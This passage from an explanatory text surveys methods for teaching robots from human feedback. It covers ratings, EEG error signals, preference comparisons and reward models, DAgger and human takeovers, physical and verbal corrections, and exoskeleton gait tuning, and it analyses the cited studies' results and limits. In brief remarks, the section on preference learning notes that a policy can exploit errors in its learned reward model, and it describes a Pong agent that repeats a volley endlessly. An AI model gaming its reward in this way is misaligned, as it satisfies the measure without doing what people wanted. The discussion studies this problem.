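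The delay setting has to suit the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) used a delay of just over a second for a slower task.

TAMER learned only three of the five behaviours and tended to forget them. In one test, the trainer used many rapid presses to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and also taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer praised it once for this, it drove forward.

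This odd result occurs because TAMER learns to predict the trainer's approval and treats each score as an example of it. Suppose the rapid presses added up to 10 and the predicted approval for driving forward was 3. A single press worth 1 then pulls the prediction for staying still down from 10 towards 1, possibly below the 3 for driving forward. In COACH, any praise makes staying still more likely. The result shows a weakness in TAMER, but it came from a single trainer who knew both algorithms, so it doesn't show how often novices would run into the problem.

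### Brain signals as scores

Pressing keys to give feedback takes attention away from other work. In Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, 13 people tensed their forearm muscles to help control a simulated robot arm, much as the wearer of a prosthesis might, while also pressing keys to reward or punish it. The added task did not significantly change the arm's accuracy, but several participants found it hard to concentrate on both tasks. They also gave less feedback just after the target position changed, when they had to adjust their muscles.

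Some researchers have tried to infer people's judgments without asking for them. When a person sees a robot make a mistake, an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, often shows a characteristic response called an error-related potential. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a neural network to estimate the probability p that a stretch of EEG contained this response, and used 1 − p as part of a robot's reward.

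The robot was a simulated arm that had to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles. The researchers trained it with three different rewards, using EEG from 12 people for one of them. In the last third of training, the arm completed the task as follows:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Success and collisions only | 0% |
| Success and collisions, plus the EEG signal | 39% |
| Success and collisions, plus closeness to an ideal path | 54% |

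The network classified between 70 and 90 per cent of the EEG segments correctly for most people, and even this fairly unreliable signal helped the arm learn. However, the 12 participants never saw the arm, because the researchers replayed recordings from an earlier study in which these people had watched a different robot. The recordings couldn't reflect anyone's opinion of how the simulated arm moved, so the experiment tested learning from a noisy error detector, not learning people's preferences.

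In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) detected error potentials as they occurred in seven people, with a balanced accuracy of 91 per cent. A simulated robot used them as live feedback to learn which action went with which hand gesture, and the team then tried the method on a real robot. A review, *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, found 13 relevant articles, all from laboratories, where people can sit still and watch for mistakes.

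### From scores to comparisons

Scores are hard to keep consistent. One passenger's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5, and the dog experiment shows that a rating can depend on what came before it. If people instead watch two clips and pick the better one, a strict judge and a lenient one can give the same answer.

To turn these answers into a reward model, researchers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards of two clips, each the sum of the rewards at every step. The probability that a person prefers the first clip is

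P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

This is the maximum-entropy formula for paths, applied to a choice between two. If the totals are 2 and 1, a person will prefer the first clip about 73 per cent of the time. Similarly, the difference between two players' chess ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

People also press the wrong button or stop paying attention. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) allowed for this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by assuming that a tenth of answers are random. In the example, the probability becomes 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 71%. The allowance matters more when the gap between the clips' totals is large. Without it, a mistaken answer about clips with totals of 12 and 2 would have almost zero probability under the model, and fitting that one answer might change the rewards a great deal.

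The computer fits the reward model by minimising

loss = the sum, over all comparisons, of −log P(the clip the person chose)

With the basic formula and natural logarithms, the loss increases by 0.31 when someone chooses a clip with a total of 2 over one with a total of 1, and by 1.31 when they make the opposite choice. Surprising answers therefore influence the model more. If 73 out of 100 people choose the first clip, the loss is smallest when the gap between the totals is about 1. If all 100 choose it, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. So the gap reflects how consistently people choose, which isn't always how strongly they prefer one clip. If everyone agreed that one ride was very slightly smoother than another, the model would still learn a large difference in reward.

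Comparisons also can't determine the zero point of the reward. Suppose two clips each last two steps, with rewards of 1 and 1 in the first clip and 1 and 0 in the second. Adding 5 to every step changes the totals from 2 and 1 to 12 and 11, but the difference is still 1, so the probability is still 73 per cent. In general, adding a constant c to each of k steps multiplies every term in the formula by exp(kc), which cancels out.

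Adding a constant to every step's reward affects the comparison when the clips have different lengths. If the second clip had a third step with a reward of 0, adding 5 to every step would make the totals 12 and 16, and the model would predict that only 2 per cent of people prefer the first clip. The constant also matters when a task can end early. If a walking robot gains an extra point at every step, it benefits from staying upright longer, but if it loses a point at every step, it may get the highest total by falling over at once. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to average zero. They also removed early endings from their tasks, mainly because an ending could have revealed part of the goal.

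### Training the reward model and the policy together

Researchers had already used human comparisons in reinforcement learning, but mostly on small problems or with features chosen by hand. Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, applied them to deep neural networks. Their system ran three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acted in a simulator or game, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to increase the reward predicted by the reward model.
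2. The program chose pairs of clips from this behaviour and sent them to a person, who picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them.
3. The program fitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far and passed the updated model to the first process.

The clips lasted 1 to 2 seconds, and people took 3 to 5 seconds to answer. People had to judge less than 1 per cent of the program's behaviour because the reward model could score the rest.

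Christiano and colleagues tested this on eight simulated robot tasks whose reward functions they knew but hid from the program. With 700 human comparisons per task, which took about 35 to 60 minutes, the program nearly matched reinforcement learning that used the true reward. On most tasks, human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as perfect answers computed from the hidden reward. They were more useful on the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

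Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. The program never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than a standard algorithm that used the real score. That algorithm rarely overtook another car by chance, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Nobody had a reward function for a backflip, but after 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. The researchers made the comparisons and judged the result themselves, so there is no independent score. The experiment still shows that people can teach a movement they could not demonstrate or easily write as a formula.

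Christiano and colleagues also tested gathering all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The comparisons in these tests were computed without error, so human mistakes weren't the cause. The early clips came from an unskilled player, and a reward model trained on them covered only part of the game. The remedy, as with DAgger, is to keep collecting feedback on the situations the current policy gets into. Even then, the policy can still exploit errors in the reward model.

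In 2019 researchers at OpenAI adapted the method to language models, with people comparing pieces of text instead of clips. It later became a standard way to train chatbots.

### Choosing which clips to compare

Human answers are expensive, so it makes sense to ask about the pairs that will improve the reward model most. One way to find them is to train several reward models on different random samples of the answers and see where they disagree. If three models give the first clip a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance of being preferred, at least one of them is wrong, and an answer gives evidence about which. If all three predict 50 per cent, the two clips may be equally good and an answer may add little, so a 50 per cent prediction from one model is not enough to identify a useful pair.

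Christiano and colleagues used three models in this way. They generated ten times as many pairs as they needed and showed people the ones on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Disagreement measures how uncertain the reward is, but not whether resolving that uncertainty would improve the policy. For example, the models may disagree most about a strange movement that the policy will soon stop producing. Christiano and colleagues suggest choosing pairs by the expected value of the information instead, which is harder to calculate.

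Clip length also matters. People need some time to understand even the shortest clip, and beyond that, judging time grows roughly in proportion to clip length. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose the shortest clips for which the initial time needed to understand the clip no longer dominated the judging time. Researchers have also used comparisons to tune exoskeletons, since a wearer can compare two settings by walking with each.

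### Separate comparisons for speed, care and cleanliness

Asking which of two clips is better overall can hide a difficult trade-off. One robot may pick up a slice of toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, while another uses a spatula but drops the toast. An annotator (a person who labels data) has to decide how much hygiene matters compared with not dropping food. This is the same problem as choosing the weight w for the comfortable car. Annotators may use different weights without stating them, and the reward model then has to fit contradictory answers.

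Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, ask for a separate comparison on each of several axes, such as speed, care or cleanliness. The annotators can name these axes in their own words. For each pair of recordings τ₁ and τ₂, the loss is

loss = −Σₖ log σ((2yₖ − 1) × (r(τ₁ | lₖ) − r(τ₂ | lₖ)))

Here lₖ is the name of axis k, and r(τ | lₖ) is the reward model's score for a recording on that axis. The answer yₖ is 1 if the annotator preferred the first recording and 0 otherwise, so multiplying by 2yₖ − 1 flips the sign only when yₖ is 0. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the Bradley-Terry formula again. An annotator can now say that the first robot was faster and the second was cleaner without contradiction. The reward model is a single network that reads the axis name as text, so it can treat "speed" and "fast" as similar.

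Torne and colleagues then score every recording on each axis and add the scores to the robot's instruction. The policy, based on the vision-language-action model π0.5, learns to reproduce each recording given its scores. To get good behaviour, an operator requests high scores. Training doesn't require a formula that combines the axes, but the operator still has to trade them off when choosing which scores to request.

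The researchers tested Freeform Preference Learning on a real robot arm that set a table, put toast on a plate, folded shorts and placed a cube in a chosen bowl. They compared it with four alternatives: behaviour cloning, behaviour cloning with successful attempts added to the data, and two versions of learning from a single overall preference. One version used the same number of pairs as the new method, and the other used more pairs to bring its number of answers closer to the new method's. Each method made 20 attempts at each task. Freeform Preference Learning succeeded 75 per cent of the time on average, compared with 37 per cent for the best alternative, behaviour cloning with added successes.

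Part of this gap comes from the cube task, where the other methods could not be told which bowl to use. The difference is still large on the remaining three tasks, where the averages are 73 and 40 per cent. The method beat the best alternative on each task by 17 points for the table, 40 for the toast, 25 for the shorts and 38 for the cube. With 20 attempts per task, the success rates for toast, shorts and cube are uncertain by roughly 10 points either way.

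For the toast task, annotators compared 295 pairs of recordings and made about 1,477 judgments, five per pair, under 41 labels. Many labels were near-synonyms, and the researchers trained the policy on five axes. Each judgment took a little over half as long as an overall preference, because annotators could answer several questions after watching a pair once. Judging a pair on all five questions must therefore have taken about 2.7 times as long as giving one overall preference.

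According to the paper's appendix, annotators named their own axes only for tasks such as the toast, while the researchers set the axes in advance for the table, the shorts and the cube. The results therefore support judging several axes separately more than they support letting annotators invent the axes.

In simulation, Torne and colleagues added two more alternatives. Weighted regression used the same multi-axis reward model but gave more weight to recordings with high average scores. Advantage conditioning, adapted from Physical Intelligence's RECAP method, learned from success, failure and time taken. In object rearrangement, the robot had to put two objects in the right boxes in the right order without dropping them. In the peg task, it had to place a nut on the right-hand peg quickly. In the reversed version, the same trained policy had to use the left-hand peg. Throughput combines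 speed and success, and higher is better.

| Method | Object rearrangement, success rate | Right-hand peg, throughput | Left-hand peg, throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 4% | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Cloning with added successes | 9% | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Weighted regression | 18% | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Advantage conditioning | 17% | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Single preference, same number of pairs | 73% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
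| Single preference, same number of answers | 79% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 84% | 1.19 | 1.24 |

The separate axes made little clear difference to object rearrangement, where the 5-point lead over the best single-preference version is smaller than the uncertainty in the results. Weighted regression used the multi-axis reward model but succeeded only 18 per cent of the time, while both single-preference versions trained the policy on scores and did far better. Most of the improvement on this task therefore seems to come from how the policy used the scores.

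The peg task gives stronger evidence for separate axes. The training data contained fast and slow recordings for the left-hand peg but only slow ones for the right. When the researchers asked for both speed and the right-hand peg, the robot placed the nut faster than in any of the right-hand recordings. It took 253 simulation steps on average, compared with 334 for the fastest alternative. The researchers couldn't request this combination with a single overall score, because it doesn't separate speed from the choice of peg.

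Torne and colleagues acknowledge that people's comparisons remain costly and that operators must choose suitable scores to request. Requesting a score far above any in the training data may produce unpredictable behaviour. The policy also works only with the axes fixed during training, so adding another one later, such as noise, requires retraining.

### Who decides when to give feedback

People working alongside a robot can rate it whenever they like or only when it asks. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) compared these two approaches in virtual reality in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their review of human-robot collaboration screened 199 records and included 20 studies, only one of which measured whether people felt safe.

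In the experiment, 44 people sorted crates by colour in a virtual workshop while a humanoid robot brought and removed the crates. They answered with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. For 21 participants, the question appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other 23 opened it themselves whenever they wanted. Afterwards, everyone filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt.

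| | Question appeared automatically | Participant opened the question |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of ratings | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Share of positive ratings | 93% | 78% |

The automatic questions produced more ratings without a detectable increase in mental effort, but the voluntary ratings matched people's reported feelings of safety more closely. The 95 per cent credible interval for this difference, on the statistical model's scale, was 0.13 to 1.9. People who chose when to respond could rate the robot just after it came too close, whereas a scheduled question might appear when the robot was behaving well, even if it had alarmed them a minute earlier.

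The timing and wording of the automatic question may have exaggerated this difference. The question appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have put people in a favourable mood. The robot also stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so people could reasonably call the distance "sufficient" even if it made them uncomfortable. Voluntary feedback is also incomplete, because people who say nothing may be either content or too busy to respond. Coroiu and colleagues excluded four further participants who gave no ratings. The robot followed a fixed navigation program, so the experiment measured how informative the ratings were, but not whether a robot trained on them would keep a more comfortable distance.

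## Learning from human corrections and takeovers

A robot can learn from a thumbs-down that it came too close to someone, but not which path it should have taken. A correction, in which a person changes or replaces the robot's action while it is working, also provides a better action. Corrections happen in situations the robot got into by itself, which are rare in ordinary demonstrations.

### DAgger

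Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tackled the compounding errors of cloned policies by collecting data in the situations that the policy itself reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), has four steps:

1. An expert performs the task, and the program trains a first policy to copy the expert's actions.
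2. The robot runs this policy, mistakes included, while the program records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken.
4. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything and returns to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the designer keeps the policy that performs best in a validation test.

To compare the growth of error, let T be the number of steps in the task and ε the chance that the policy's action differs from the expert's. If one step can cost at most 1, a cloned policy's extra cost over the whole task is at most T²ε. For DAgger, the limit is about

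u × T × ε

plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in situations that the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert handles everything afterwards. With ε = 0.001 and u = 5, the limits for a 100-step task are 10 for cloning and 0.5 for DAgger, leaving the constant aside. For a 200-step task, they are 40 and 1.

The improvement depends on u. A driver can bring a car back from the edge of its lane in a few steps, so u is small there. If the car goes over a cliff, u can be as large as the number of steps left, and the limit is no better than for cloning. The policy must also be flexible enough to match the expert in normal driving and in every kind of recovery, or ε will stay high.

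Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart could fall off a track floating in space. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. When the policy learned only from the expert's own laps, more laps didn't help, because they were nearly identical. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so the recordings didn't show how to get past an obstacle from right beside it.

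### Letting the person decide when to take over

In the basic version of DAgger, the expert supplies steering commands that the car doesn't carry out. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that this lowers label quality, because people rely on a machine's response to control it well. DAgger can also switch between the expert and the policy at random from one step to the next, but then the car responds to only some of the driver's movements. This may feel like a delay to the driver, and people tend to overcorrect when they sense they have lost some control.

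In the human-gated version, the policy drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes full control, steers the car back to safety and returns control to the policy. The program records labels only during these takeovers and retrains the policy after each round.

Kelly and colleagues tested the methods on a two-lane road where the policy had to weave between stationary cars spaced roughly 30 metres apart. All the methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labelled actions, then added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. In a test with a real car and simulated obstacles, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the human-gated policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that the real-car data are limited, and these counts are too small to show a difference between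 the two versions of DAgger. In simulation, however, ordinary DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the policy had more control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay had spoiled the labels.

The takeovers also helped show where the policy was unreliable. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and Kelly and colleagues measured how much the networks disagreed each time the driver took over. They averaged the last quarter of these measurements to get a threshold. In simulation, the policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started in situations where disagreement was above the threshold as when it started below it. A later system could use such a threshold to hand control to a more cautious controller.

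### A push as evidence about the objective

Human-gated DAgger learns what the person did, but not what they wanted. The robot arm of Losey and colleagues, which carries a mug of coffee to a table, instead uses each push to revise the weights in its objective. It does so in three steps:

1. The controller yields to the push, so the arm moves with the person's hand.
2. The program bends the planned path in the direction of the push. It keeps both ends fixed and moves the neighbouring points too, so that the new path stays smooth. It treats the result as a path that the person would prefer.
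3. The program changes the weights and plans the whole path again.

The update rule for the weights is

θ(new) = θ(old) + α × (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

where θ is the list of weights, Φ is the list of feature totals along a path, and α sets how much one push counts. Suppose the push raises the total for closeness to the table from 3 to 5 but also tilts the mug, so the total for uprightness falls from 8 to 7.6. With α = 0.1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.2. The weight on uprightness falls by 0.04, although nobody wanted a tilted mug.

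To reduce such side effects, a second version updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, in this case closeness. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who tended to pull the mug towards their own body by accident while lowering it. This person had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated only one. However, someone who wants to change two features has to correct them at different moments.

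In one study, ten people pushed a physical robot arm to correct it when it tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. On all three tasks, they spent less time and effort correcting the robot when it learned from their pushes than when it yielded and then resumed its old path. The researchers had shown them the desired movement beforehand, so the study tested whether pushes can convey a known objective, not whether people's spontaneous pushes reveal their own preferences.

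The update rule treats each push as independent evidence, which can be misleading. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) considers robot arms that must move a bag past cabinets without squashing it. A push that moves one arm clear of a cabinet might squash the bag until the person also moves the other arm, so the robot should interpret the two pushes together.

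### Corrections during trial and error

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025) combines corrections with a reward for success. A person first controls the robot for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of the task finished and 1,000 of the task unfinished. A program learns from these examples to recognise success in camera images, and the robot receives a reward only when it finishes the task. The person also records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises while the person watches and takes over with a hand controller when it gets stuck or is about to fail.

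The program stores demonstrations in one memory, the robot's practice in another, and corrections in both. It draws half of each training batch from each memory, so a few minutes of human action still influence the policy after hours of practice. An actor-critic algorithm learns from both memories and, unlike DAgger, does not require the policy to copy the person. The critic's estimate of a correction's value depends on the rewards that follow, so the policy can abandon a clumsy correction when it finds something better.

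Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when people made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task for the robot, especially early in training. Doing so causes the critic to overestimate the value of situations from which the robot could not yet succeed alone.

The table shows six of the tasks. For most of them, the imitation policy came from human-gated DAgger, with the same number of attempts and a similar number of corrections. For the Jenga task, it came from cloning 50 demonstrations.

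| Task | Training time, hours | Success, imitation | Success, reinforcement learning | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
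| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% | not reported | not reported |

Over 12 tasks with 100 trials each, imitation succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time on average, while the new method succeeded in every trial. A robot that succeeds 100 times in a row could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. The new method was also 1.8 times as fast on average, because discounting favours finishing sooner.

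The two methods received comparable human help, but only reinforcement learning used the success detector and learned from uncorrected practice. The gap therefore shows how much reward and practice can add to corrections. To test what the corrections contributed, Luo and colleagues replaced them with 200 demonstrations on three tasks. Success fell to 48 per cent for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard, but stayed at 100 per cent for flipping an object in a pan. With neither corrections nor demonstrations, the robot failed at all three. Corrections thus mattered most where the robot had to keep adjusting its movement during contact. The Jenga robot learned without corrections, from 30 demonstrations and its own practice, because correcting a whip in mid-swing is impractical.

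The policies still worked when people moved the motherboard or forced the gripper open. However, Luo and colleagues did not test them in unstructured environments, and they trained a new policy from scratch for each task.

### RECAP

At the company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, used corrections and practice to improve a vision-language-action model that could already attempt many tasks. Their method, RECAP, repeats three steps:

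1. The robot attempts the task, sometimes alone and sometimes with an expert who can take over. People label each attempt a success or a failure.
2. The program trains a value function on all the data so far.
3. The program uses the value function to label the recorded actions as better or worse, and retrains the policy with these labels.

The reward at each step is

- 0 at the last step of a successful attempt;
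- −C at the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large constant;
- −1 at every other step.

There is no discount factor, so in a successful attempt the total reward from any moment is minus the number of steps still to go. The value function predicts this total from the camera images and the instruction. It learns from the totals the recorded attempts achieved, whereas the critic in ordinary actor-critic methods learns partly from its own predictions. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their choice is less optimal in theory, but they found it simple and highly reliable.

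To judge an action, the program calculates how much better things went than expected over the next N steps:

advantage = rewards over N steps + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the value function predicts 300 more steps, or a value of −300. If it predicts 230 more after the robot has worked for 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = +20, because the robot has saved 20 steps. If it still predicts 280, the advantage is −30. (The real system scales these values to lie between −1 and 0.)

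The program adds "Advantage: positive" to the model's text input for an action if the advantage is above a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Human corrections always get the positive label, regardless of their calculated advantage. The model learns to reproduce all the actions, each with its label. In use, the input always contains "Advantage: positive", which steers the model towards actions that did better than expected. Freeform Preference Learning uses requested scores in a similar way.

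Amin and colleagues measured throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, which combines speed and reliability. For cardboard box assembly, they collected 600 autonomous attempts and 360 attempts with corrections in each of two rounds. Throughput fell after the first round but reached twice its starting level after the second. Compared with a version whose task-specific training used only demonstrations, RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso. The final model succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on every task except the varied laundry.

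Two experiments used no corrections. In one, the robot folded T-shirts and shorts, and throughput rose by 50 per cent after two rounds of 300 attempts. In the other, the researchers laid out a T-shirt so that the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down. They counted an attempt as a success only if the collar faced up and the robot finished within 200 seconds. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. People still judged the results, but RECAP corrected this fault without anyone demonstrating the right fold. The box experiment mixed corrected and autonomous attempts, so its improvement can't be credited to the corrections alone.

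### Are corrections always good?

Amin and colleagues write that labelling every correction as positive makes sense if experts always choose good actions. They also give reasons to doubt this. A takeover disrupts the task, even experts can't guarantee consistent quality, and corrections do little for subtler qualities such as overall speed. They therefore see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself.

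Suppose an expert had been in control in the example above during the 50 steps that lowered the prediction only from 300 to 280. The program would label this slow work positive despite its advantage of −30, and the policy would learn to imitate it. The rule may still help, because the value function is likely to be least accurate in the unusual situations where people intervene, and a good recovery may begin by undoing earlier work, such as a badly folded flap. A label calculated from the advantage could then discourage an action that the robot needed to learn.

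The method of Luo and colleagues does not use the rule. It estimates the value of a correction from the rewards that follow it. They expect its advantage over imitation to be larger when corrections are worse, as is more likely in complex tasks. But it learns these values from many attempts at one short task, whereas RECAP has to improve a large model on long tasks with a few hundred attempts per round.

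In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) adapted RECAP to a humanoid robot that restocks supermarket shelves with crisps, and kept its rule of labeling human corrections as positive. They were more selective with the original demonstrations. They advise cutting hesitations and failed movements but keeping recoveries, and they prefer consistent actions in similar situations because a policy may otherwise learn an ineffective average. The same checks could remove poor corrections before the program labels them positive. They also found that repeated rounds can eventually make the policy worse, as the robot's own attempts come to dominate the data.

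### What a missing takeover means

A missing takeover is as ambiguous as a missing rating, and its value as evidence depends on the supervisor's attentiveness. Suppose 5 per cent of the robot's movements are faulty, and the supervisor takes over during 90 per cent of the faulty ones and 1 per cent of the good ones. A movement without a takeover has a 0.5 per cent chance of being faulty. If a tired supervisor catches only 30 per cent of the faults, that chance rises to 3.6 per cent, not far below the original 5 per cent.

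Some faults happen too fast for anyone to catch. Kelly and colleagues state that their method is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly recognise a dangerous situation and react. Even when the person does react, the fault usually began before the takeover, so the last second before it may contain the robot's worst action.

People also let small faults pass because correcting them takes effort. Losey and colleagues model this by subtracting λ × (force)² from the person's reward, where λ sets how much effort matters. If lowering a mug adds 2 points to someone's reward but the effort of pushing subtracts 3, they will leave the mug where it is. A missing push therefore means only that the fault wasn't worth correcting, not that the person approved of it. Someone with a weak arm would push less often than a stronger person with the same preferences.

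None of these methods assumes that an action was good just because nobody corrected it. Human-gated DAgger records no labels during uncorrected driving, and Losey and colleagues' robot arm leaves its weights unchanged when nobody pushes it. RECAP and Luo and colleagues' system learn from uncorrected actions but use the reward to judge them. This works for faults that the reward measures, such as dropping a part or taking too long, but a robot that folds a shirt quickly while its elbow passes close to someone's face could still earn a positive label.

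### Corrections in words

A push can adjust the weights of features the robot already has. If distance to a laptop isn't among them, Losey and colleagues' robot will attribute the push to some other feature, such as height above the table. A person can instead name the missing feature in a sentence.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that accepts typed corrections such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model uses the sentence to edit the robot's list of features in three steps:

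1. It adds distance to the laptop, and writes the code to calculate it, unless an existing feature already covers this concern.
2. It infers a more general intention and widens the feature to cover other electronic devices.
3. It removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

The robot then estimates the weights from demonstrations with the maximum-entropy method. The words determine which features matter, and the demonstrations determine how much.

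In seven simulated navigation tasks, graded from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and asking the language model to rewrite the whole list at once gave scores from 0.64 to 0.99. The researchers designed the tasks around the three kinds of edit, so the results show that each kind can be necessary, but not how often people's corrections require it.

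Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated robot arm, five in a row with each of three methods. They rated FLEX's task performance, understanding of their intentions and avoidance of unintended consequences significantly higher than those of the method that only added features. The researchers had told participants which preference to teach, and they simulated the arm for safety because some of the other methods made it move erratically. Afterwards, the researchers combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm. FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence, but nobody corrected the real arm while it was moving.

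FLEX can't use a sentence such as "Stay even further away from the laptop", because the sentence changes a feature's weight and FLEX uses language only to identify features. Under the rule of Losey and colleagues, a person could convey this change by pushing the robot away from the laptop. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but can fail for unusual ones. If someone wants coffee kept away from the laptop but doesn't mind it passing over an old calculator, widening the feature to all electronics gives the robot a preference the person doesn't have.

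## Human preferences combined with conventional controllers

The wearer of a motorised exoskeleton reacts too slowly to steer its joints from moment to moment. People take almost 0.3 seconds to respond to an error, and in that time a controller running at 500 Hz updates its motor commands about 140 times. But after a short walk, the wearer can tell whether one gait feels better than another. Engineers can therefore use a fast sensor-driven loop to control the movement, and slower human judgments to decide how the machine should move.

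This separation by speed works if the fast loop finishes responding before the slow one changes its command. Suppose a joint controller removes 63 per cent of its remaining tracking error every 0.05 seconds. If a new target arrives after 0.1 seconds, about 14 per cent of the old error remains, and the outer loop has to allow for it. After one second, only about two billionths remain. Someone who walks for 20 seconds before answering is therefore judging the settled behaviour, and doesn't need to understand the controller.

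The engineer can also test the fast loop in advance, but only with the settings they anticipated. This limitation matters little when people use their preferences to choose among a few tested settings, but it matters more when those preferences shape a whole cost function or change what a learned policy does.

### Choosing a gait for an exoskeleton

Wandercraft's Atalante exoskeleton has 12 motorised joints and can walk without crutches. Engineers compute its gaits beforehand. For each combination of features such as step length and step duration, an optimisation program looks for joint movements that repeat stably from one step to the next, and adds them to a library. Proportional-derivative controllers at the joints then follow the chosen gait, while a higher-level controller adjusts their targets using sensor readings.

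The library doesn't show which gait a particular person will find comfortable. Energy use, a common measure for other exoskeletons, is no help here because the wearer does not have to make any effort to walk. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, therefore developed CoSpar, an algorithm that repeats four steps:

1. The program estimates how much the wearer would like each gait in the library.
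2. It uses these estimates to choose the next gait.
3. The wearer tries the gait and says whether it was better or worse than the previous one, or expresses no preference. The wearer can also suggest a change, such as a slightly longer step.
4. The program updates its estimates.

The estimates come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every gait a predicted liking and an uncertainty. It assumes that people like similar gaits about equally. Before any answers arrive, the correlation between the likings of two gaits is

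exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between them and ℓ is a length scale that the researchers choose. With ℓ = 3 cm, step lengths 1 cm apart have a correlation of 0.95, and step lengths 8 cm apart have a correlation of only 0.03. An answer about one gait thus also says something about its neighbours.

The model allows for inconsistent answers by adding random noise to the wearer's impression of each gait. If f₁ and f₂ are the true likings and σ is the typical size of the noise, the probability that the wearer prefers the first gait is

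P = Φ((f₁ − f₂) / (√2 × σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the likings differ by exactly σ, the wearer picks the better gait 76 per cent of the time. This is close to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses a slightly different curve.

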